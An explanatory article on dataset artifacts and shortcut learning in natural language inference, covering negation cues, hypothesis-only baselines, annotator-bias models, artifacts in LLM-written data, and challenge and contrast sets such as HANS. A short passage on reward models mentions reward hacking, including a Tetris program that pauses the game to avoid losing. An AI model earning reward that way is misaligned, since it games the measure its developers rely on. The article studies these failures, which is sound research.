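# Dataset artifacts and shortcut learning in natural language processing, and how to reduce them

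## What dataset artifacts and shortcuts are

A dataset artifact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people made the data rather than from the task the data should teach. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model can learn from such a regularity. The rule gives right answers on the training data and on similar test data, but it doesn't perform the intended task, and it fails once the regularity is gone. Both ideas apply across machine learning. In natural language processing, a much-studied case involves the word "not".

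In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first. Paid workers wrote the second sentences in its training data, and a worker who needs a contradiction can easily write one by negating something. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the worker's contradiction is that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A model trained on thousands of such examples can score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation. The usual test won't expose this shortcut, because the same kind of workers wrote the test sentences under the same instructions.

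Now take a pair in which the negation is harmless. The first sentence reports that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway *Lion King* is dwindling, and the second that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The second follows from the first. One of the best models of 2017 called it a contradiction, as Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, found when they went through a sample of 100 of its mistakes. They put 13% of the sample down to words like "no" and "not". Sorting errors by eye only suggests a cause, but the cue is certainly in the data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only the second sentences still had "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its top signs of contradiction. (Ignoring a "not" is a different fault, which Yoon, Lim and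 colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found in recent models in 37–71% of cases.)

### The task and its two large datasets

The task here is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model gets a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. The dataset records one label as the correct answer for each pair. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it could be either. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrate this with a premise about two dogs running through a field. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be fully grown and may not be chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction,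 because a dog can't run and sit at the same time.

That last label depends on assuming that both sentences are about the same dogs at the same moment. Similarly, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences in a pair to the same photograph.

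Their dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. They recruited about 2,500 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels because workers had to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

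Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed SNLI with MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. SNLI's photo captions describe only concrete scenes, and the best models had already come within a few points of human accuracy on it. MNLI therefore takes its premises from ten kinds of English, including phone calls, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. The method for collecting hypotheses hardly changed. A group of 387 workers read premises and wrote three sentences for each, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect, which gave about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

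Both teams checked their labels. For about a tenth of SNLI, four more workers labelled each pair, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. This kind of check catches wrong labels but not artifacts, because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artifact doesn't make any particular example incorrect. The bamboo seller who takes no money really does contradict the premise, but the sample as a whole has too many contradictions of that kind.

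### A regularity in the data, a rule in the model

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, such as the presence of "not" or the length of the hypothesis. The correlation between "not" and the contradiction label in SNLI is an artifact in the data. A model takes a shortcut if it predicts contradiction because "not" is present. The shortcut is a fact about that particular model, so a dataset can contain the artifact even if a model trained on it doesn't take the shortcut.

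Counting words in a dataset can reveal cues that a model could exploit, but you have to test the model to learn whether it uses them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show this with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with similar designs but different initial training on text. They had another model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a cue without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the prediction changed. BERT depended on negation cues, and RoBERTa was unaffected by three contradiction cues that BERT used. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold in the data.

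Researchers also use the term "spurious correlation" for a link between a feature and a label that a model should not rely on, though they disagree about the exact definition.

Whether a test can reveal a shortcut depends on where the test data came from. In-distribution test data are produced in the same way as the training data, while out-of-distribution test data are produced differently. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the first case as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$ and the second as $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $P$ is the probability of the two occurring together. Splitting one dataset at random into training and test data gives an in-distribution test, and any artifact in the training data will also be in the test data.

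By this standard, MNLI's mismatched test set is only partly out-of-distribution. Its premises come from new genres, but workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions, so the hypotheses contain the same kinds of artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 54% right on the matched set and 52% on the mismatched one. Always giving the most common label gets about 35%.

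Counterexamples expose a shortcut because it gives the wrong label on them. The *Lion King* pair is one, but in-distribution data contain few. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups, one for each label with and without a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Entailments with a negation word made up 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. A model could get every such pair wrong and its average accuracy would barely change. Their BERT model was right on 82.5% of the test pairs overall and on 65.7% in its worst group.

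### The stages of training

Remedies for shortcuts apply at different stages of a model's training or use. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict next or missing words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an alternative called in-context learning, which puts the task in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples (usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3), and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Balancing a dataset before fine-tuning affects the weights the model learns, while adding context to a prompt can help a model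 that has already been trained.

Brown and colleagues favored prompting over fine-tuning partly because of shortcuts. They argued that the risk of exploiting spurious correlations grows as models become more powerful and training data becomes narrower, and fine-tuning trains a very powerful model on very narrow data. Zero-shot prompting should avoid this problem unless the correlation appears throughout the pretraining text. They didn't test this argument, since they didn't fine-tune GPT-3.

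The handful of examples in a few-shot prompt can share an accidental pattern, just as a dataset can. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes a task about whether bets are worth making. In its worked examples, every bet worth making also happened to pay off. The paper reports that smaller models answered more or less at random, while larger ones could follow the accidental pattern and were then consistently wrong about good bets that lost and bad bets that won.

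### Where the idea came from

Dataset builders had encountered the problem before it had a settled name, but several findings between 2016 and 2018 made it hard to ignore. One came from reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. In 2016, Chen, Bolton and Manning used a simple classifier with eight hand-made features to beat many neural networks on a well-known set of questions built from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models on five such benchmarks with either the question or the passage withheld. On some tasks, the models did nearly as well as they had with both, or better. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they did much worse, as they should when a task needs both parts.

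Story completion is an even clearer example. The model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The dataset was built carefully, with the same person writing both endings of each pair, and nine simple methods had all scored near chance. Yet in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reached 72.4% accuracy with a classifier that read only the endings, 2.3 points below the best system at the time. The classifier could do this because people write slightly differently when asked to write a wrong ending. A year later, Gururangan and colleagues reported a similar result for NLI. They classified 67% of SNLI hypotheses correctly without the premises, and called the patterns that made this possible annotation artifacts.

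The word "not" also served as a shortcut in a task about arguments. BERT scored 77% on the task, within three points of untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) traced this score to cue words, especially "not". On a version of the data in which each cue appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, BERT's best run scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

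Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this result and failures in quite different fields were the same phenomenon. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because it had learned to look for the grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but poorly on those from new ones, because it had learned to tell the hospitals apart. The phenomenon has older names, such as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler.

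Geirhos and colleagues classify the decision rules a model could follow by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on an in-distribution test. This last group includes the intended rule and all the shortcuts, and only an out-of-distribution test can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A model could sort these pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and an in-distribution test could not show which rule it used. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have learned this shortcut because its design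 makes it largely insensitive to position. As with BERT and RoBERTa, the data make a shortcut possible, and the model's design and training determine whether the model learns it.

A model that has learned a shortcut does generalise, but in an unintended way. For example, it can apply the "not" rule to sentences it has not seen before. Calling a rule a shortcut presupposes an intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule depends on the observer. Everyone agrees that stars and moons should be classified by shape, but the intended rule for a language task is often harder to state, and much of the disagreement over spurious correlations stems from this difficulty.

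### Why it still matters

None of this depends on NLI or on models from 2018. The conditions recur wherever developers test, fine-tune or reward a model with data that somebody collected. For testing, the consequence is that a high score on a benchmark with artifacts is compatible with having the ability and with lacking it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the score just as well. (They add that neural networks can acquire such abilities. The score alone just doesn't settle it.)

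Having language models write fine-tuning data in place of hurried workers doesn't seem to eliminate dataset artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that NLI datasets written by GPT-4 and other models also contain words that give away the label. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on the hypotheses from GPT-4, so the label was, if anything, easier to predict from the machine-written hypotheses.

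Shortcuts matter more in rewards, because the model trains towards whatever the reward measures. Developers often collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to train the main model. If the judgements contain artifacts, the reward model can learn a shortcut and pass it on. This overlaps with reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in an unintended way, like the Tetris program in Geirhos and colleagues' paper that paused the game to avoid losing. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. They found that length and formatting often marked the rejected answer in one part of it, while in the safety part an apologetic refusal almost always predicted the label. They searched only the data, without running a reward model, so their results show which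 shortcuts are available but not which ones reward models use.

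## How artifacts get into the data

Many of the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI probably began as tricks that crowd workers used to write hypotheses quickly. A few of these tricks work for almost any premise. Workers can contradict a photo caption by writing that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. They can write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or a detail that the caption leaves open, and an entailed one by dropping details. Once enough workers use these tricks, a model can start to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

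### Words that go with a label

Gururangan and colleagues looked for such words with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(word, label) = \log \frac{p(word, label)}{p(word)\,p(label)}$$

The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they go together. In SNLI, entailment was associated with general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably used in place of words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach". The neutral label went with "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", along with words like "because" that introduce a reason. Contradiction went with the negations, but also with "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a cue. Counting punctuation marks as words, half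 of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw the example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed sentence calls the dogs "animals", places them "outdoors" and omits their number, while its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The same patterns appear across the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, though they infer this from the match and didn't try a different example.

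No single word gets a classifier very far. Each of the five words most tied to contradiction appeared in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MNLI's. The cues add up, though. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at which words and short word sequences occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran much the same experiment at the same time with a neural network that reads the words in order. The table gives the percentage of labels that each classifier got right without the premise. (The neural network's MNLI figures come from the development set, because the test labels weren't public.)

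| Dataset | Always the most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues also listed SNLI's "give-away" words by the share of each word's occurrences that fell under one label. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". For "tall", 93% of occurrences were in neutral examples.

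A classifier that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets tested. The gains were proportionally largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses, but datasets made in other ways had artifacts too. For one dataset, a program replaced a word in each sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and workers then judged whether the meaning stayed the same. Bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations", so a classifier could guess "not entailed" from the grammar alone.

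However, beating the baseline doesn't always mean that the data contain an artifact. Another of the ten datasets has hypotheses about whether someone or something in an event was sentient. A model can tell without the premise that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. The classifier scored 86.6% on this dataset, against 65.4% for always guessing the most common label. Using such knowledge isn't strictly wrong, as Poliak and colleagues concede, but it means that those examples don't test inference from a premise.

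### Habits of particular workers

Some patterns are specific to one worker's writing. Dataset builders often have a small group of reliable workers write most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, one worker wrote 24% of the multiple-choice science questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied such worker-specific patterns in OpenBookQA, MNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

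When BERT's input included who had written each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that could easily be chance. BERT was also trained to recognise the five most prolific writers from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

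The third experiment tested models on examples from workers who had written none of the training data. For OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five different groups of five workers. Accuracy fell for every group, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size, though the exact figures don't mean much because the test sets were tiny (the largest drop comes from about 44 questions).

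To test whether the held-out workers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific workers one at a time and moved 10–30% of each worker's examples into the training data. If the questions were just harder, this shouldn't help much. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering sets. It barely changed on MNLI, which they attributed to the dataset's size and a more even spread of work among its writers. But a classifier can label more than half of MNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, so most of MNLI's cues are probably habits that many workers share.

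### How a slight preference becomes a lasting correlation

Would a shared habit wash out if you collected enough data? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simple model of data collection to show that it wouldn't. Take a task with two labels, 0 and 1, and let $x = 1$ mean that an example contains a certain word. Start from ideal data in which the word tells you nothing about the label, so that $p(y=1 \mid x=1) = 1/2$. (Gardner and colleagues hold that this should be true of every single word in a language task, which is a contested claim.)

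An annotator draws an example from the ideal data. If it contains the word and has label 0, the annotator discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. The annotator keeps everything else.

Let $f$ be the share of ideal examples that contain the word. A draw has the word and label 1 with probability $f/2$, and the annotator keeps it. With probability $fr/2$ the annotator discards the draw and the process starts over. The probability that a collected example has both the word and label 1 is therefore

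$$p_b(y=1, x=1) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p_b(y=1, x=1) = \frac{f}{2 - fr}$$

where the subscript $b$ stands for the biased data. Counting the label-0 examples that survive as well gives the probability that a collected example has the word at all:

$$p_b(x=1) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p_b(x=1) = \frac{f(2-r)}{2 - fr}$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels $f$:

$$p_b(y=1 \mid x=1) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

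Suppose $r = 0.2$, so the annotator discards one in five of the examples that pair the word with label 0. Out of 1,000 draws with the word, the annotator keeps all 500 with label 1 and 400 of the 500 with label 0. The share with label 1 is then 500/900, or 0.556. With $r = 0$ the share is 0.5, and with $r = 1$ it is 1, so the word alone determines the label, as is roughly the case for "nobody" in SNLI.

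The size of the dataset appears nowhere in this formula. If $n$ is the number of collected examples that contain the word, the share you observe will vary around $1/(2-r)$ with variance

$$\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}$$

(Gardner and colleagues print the fraction with an extra square, which looks like a mistake because the variance of a proportion is $p(1-p)/n$.) For $r = 0.2$, the standard deviation is about 0.05 with 100 examples and 0.005 with 10,000. As the number of examples grows, the share converges to 0.556 rather than 0.5.

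Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of the outcome of annotation, not as a literal description of annotators drawing examples and throwing some away.

### Testing for the bias

What does change with $n$ is whether you can see the bias. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions, which compares the observed share $\hat{p}$ with the share $p_0$ that you'd expect from unbiased data:

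$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For the word with $r = 0.2$, $\hat{p}$ will be near 0.556 and $p_0$ is 0.5, so $z$ is about 1.1 at $n = 100$, 3.5 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 11 at $n = 10{,}000$. The usual cutoff at the 1% level is 2.33, so the test would typically miss the bias at 100 examples and easily detect it at 10,000. A bigger dataset will therefore show more artifacts by this test even if its annotators are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where far fewer words passed the significance threshold in a random sample of 24% of the data than in the full set.

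They ran the test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with $p_0 = 1/3$ because there are three labels. At the 1% level, 28,000 tests would flag about 280 words by chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the cutoff to a $z$ of about 5. (A word with $r = 0.2$ in the two-label example would need around 2,000 occurrences to reach this cutoff.) A very large number of words still exceeded the cutoff.

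Many of these words don't look like give-aways. "For" and "to" had the two highest scores for neutral, perhaps because both can introduce a purpose, and "there" had the highest score for entailment. A ranking by PMI tends to miss such words because, when the labels are balanced, PMI depends only on how unevenly a word is spread across the labels, not on how often it occurs. The $z$-test has the opposite weakness. A very common word can pass it with a correlation too small to matter, since passing only shows that the correlation isn't due to chance.

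### Whether weak correlations affect models

To test whether models learn these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs. They put the word in the premise and left the hypothesis empty, then did the reverse, and averaged the two probabilities the model gave to a label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest.

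For a model trained on SNLI, the high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, an older entailment dataset about a hundredth of the size, the increase was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the amount of data, which would fit their theory. But the two models also had different designs (ALBERT for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

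A bigger caveat, which they raise themselves, is that a one-word input is very unnatural, and a model may treat the word differently in a real sentence. They used single words because swapping words inside real sentences would have turned most of the sentences into nonsense.

Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into examples that a fastText classifier labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone and examples it got wrong. The best of three NLI models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. You would expect this gap if the models use cues in the hypothesis, though some of it may exist because the second group is harder in other ways.

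### When more annotators help

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from workers who wrote none of the training data. A natural further step is to hire more annotators. Gardner and colleagues outline when this would work, using a model in which each annotator has a separate rejection probability for each word.

If two annotators each draw 1,000 examples containing a certain word, half with label 0 and half with label 1, their biases can cancel out. If the first discards a fifth of the label 0 examples and the second discards a fifth of the label 1 examples, together they keep 900 of each, and the word is not correlated with either label. If both discard a fifth of the label 0 examples instead, they keep 1,000 examples with label 1 and 800 with label 0, so the share with label 1 is 0.556, the same as for one such annotator alone. Adding more annotators with the same bias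 would not change that share.

Adding annotators cancels out personal quirks, like those in OpenBookQA, but not biases the whole group shares, such as those from the wording of the instructions or the ordinary frequency of words. SNLI had more than six times as many workers as MNLI, yet its labels are easier to guess from the hypothesis alone, though MNLI's mix of genres may account for some of the difference. For shared biases, Gardner and colleagues suggest changing what annotators see, for instance by prompting them with pictures instead of text or giving them random words to include.

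### Data written by language models

A language model used to write NLI examples is like a single, very prolific annotator, and it seems to use the same easy strategies as human annotators. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained models on MNLI and then had them write hypotheses. A smaller model often just copied part of the premise for an entailment, or made a simple change such as adding a negation for a contradiction. A much larger model wrote more varied hypotheses.

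*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) was an early and partly successful attempt to use a model's variety while keeping people involved. GPT-3 wrote new examples modelled on small groups of difficult MNLI pairs, and workers labelled them and could revise them. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 41.6% right, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. But the new dataset also introduced new cues. Words such as "second" and "was" were associated with particular labels for no obvious reason, and a classifier that saw only the premises got 42.9%. In MNLI, the premise alone can't predict the label, because every premise comes with all three labels.

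Artifacts are much worse when language models generate the data without people or filters. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. BERT classifiers trained on those hypotheses alone, without the premises, reached 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60% on each model's data, while on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label.

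Language models introduce artifacts by repeating themselves when they generate data. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting people in the water, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse sentences, but the models could not follow this advice because they handled each premise separately. The examples in the prompt also influenced the models' wording. The example of a neutral hypothesis contained "someone", and Llama 2 used the word 4,092 times, always in neutral hypotheses.

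Mixing several models may not help much either. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did far better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the models' biases overlap. However, the experiment used only one prompt and only models from 2023.

Newer models can follow more detailed instructions, and dataset builders now list known artifacts in the prompt as things to avoid. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 when they built *SEA-NLI*, a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures. They told the model to keep the three hypotheses for each premise within four words of each other in length, and not to form contradictions by simple negation or use "might" in neutral hypotheses. They also banned frequent words that had gone with particular labels in a pilot. They still expected some artifacts to get through, so they had the model rewrite any example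 that either of two classifiers labelled correctly. Only 492 of 23,712 examples passed the first round. The number rejected doesn't measure how many contained artifacts, because one of the classifiers was a full NLI model and may have solved many examples properly.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) make a more direct comparison. They had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses in two styles for recent Wikipedia sentences. For one style, the models got MNLI's instructions and some of its training pairs. For the other, they got instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the results, and the researchers kept only the examples where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

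In the MNLI style, 39% of the contradictions contained a negation word. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of these examples right without the premise, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. In the other style, no contradiction contained a negation word, and the classifier's accuracy dropped to 41.9%. The same two models wrote both sets, so the difference comes from what they were given. The test was small, with 168 examples in one style and 148 in the other. The classifier had also learned only the cues in MNLI, so it could have missed new cues like those in GPT-3's examples.

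## How to tell whether a model uses a shortcut

SNLI's hypotheses contain enough cues for a model to guess most labels without the premises, but a model that sees both sentences may not rely on those cues. One way to find out is to test the model on examples where the cues suggest the wrong label. Ordinary test sets contain few such examples, so researchers make their own.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a test set designed around a suspected weakness. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models call a hypothesis entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. This shortcut often gives the right answer, as when the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words as the first premise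 but doesn't entail the hypothesis.

Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three versions of this shortcut, each after the first a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
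| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

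HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of its templates. Each heuristic has ten templates, five that produce entailments and five that don't. Every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise. The nouns and verbs make sense in any combination. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing it to the premise. To keep models from failing just because the grammar is unfamiliar, HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates need.

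BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS entailments it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. On the non-entailments it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, but its average over all of HANS, about 55%, makes it look as if it was guessing. It got every example wrong where swapping the subject and object changed the meaning, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

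A low score could also mean that the test is too hard or unfair. Workers on Mechanical Turk got 76% on HANS, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for such workers on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they weren't using the heuristics. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT fails on HANS because it can't represent the difference between subject and object. They added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT then scored nearly 100% on every part of HANS. So BERT can make the distinction but hadn't learned to from MNLI alone.

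That experiment also shows how a good HANS score can mislead, because a model trained on examples like those in HANS may only have learned the templates. When the added data included no entailed passive sentences, BERT replaced one shortcut with another and got every entailed passive wrong, probably because all the passives in that data were non-entailments.

Later models do better without such training. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa averaged 74% after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with an instruction but no examples. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI, while the BERT model they fine-tuned scored 52% and 84%.

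Min and colleagues then added a diagram of each sentence's meaning (an Abstract Meaning Representation) to the prompt. GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often. This helps on HANS, where models typically err by predicting entailment too often. You therefore need a model's scores on both halves of HANS, and on ordinary data, to interpret its average HANS score.

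### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from a dataset's own test examples, whereas HANS tests a suspicion researchers already had, using sentences nobody would normally write. Experts on the dataset make a small edit to an example, usually one that changes the correct label. For instance, the statement that uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that school uniforms should be worn, but supports the claim if "worn" is changed to "banned". Any artifacts in the unedited text remain, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

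The original example and its edits make up a small cluster of similar inputs. Formally, a contrast set $C(x)$ for a test example $x$ is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of the input $x'$, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In practice nobody calculates $d$. The experts judge whether an edit is small enough. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every example in it right, including the original, and its consistency score is the percentage of sets on which it manages this.

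The researchers did this for ten datasets, with models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. The table gives five of the results, in percent. (The first two DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit.)

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
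| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The method also exposed a problem in grammatical parsing, where artifacts had received less attention. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A parser that had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time. It seemed to have a fixed preference for each combination of words and to ignore what came after "with".

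Models might score lower on edited examples because those examples are harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by testing themselves on examples that other members of the team had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so some of the model's drop may be due to harder examples.

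Consistency scores also depend on the size of the sets. If a model gets each example right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will be consistent on 64% of sets of two but only 33% of sets of five. IMDb has one edit per original and BoolQ has almost five, so you can't compare their consistency scores directly.

A more basic limit is that the experts try only a few of the possible edits, so a contrast set can show that a model has gone wrong but not that it has learned the right rule. To identify the shortcut, you also have to sort the edits by type and see which ones cause the errors. On DROP, for example, the model did much worse when the experts changed the order of events than when they added a step of reasoning.

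Most edits took only one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by looking for a particular model's mistakes, because the edited examples would then reflect that model's quirks.

### Hiding or replacing part of the input

A partial-input test withholds something the task requires, such as the premise in NLI. Researchers usually train a separate model on what remains. This measures the cues in the dataset, but people often conclude that models trained on the full input must be using them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that this doesn't follow, since a model that could rely on the cues alone may still use the full input.

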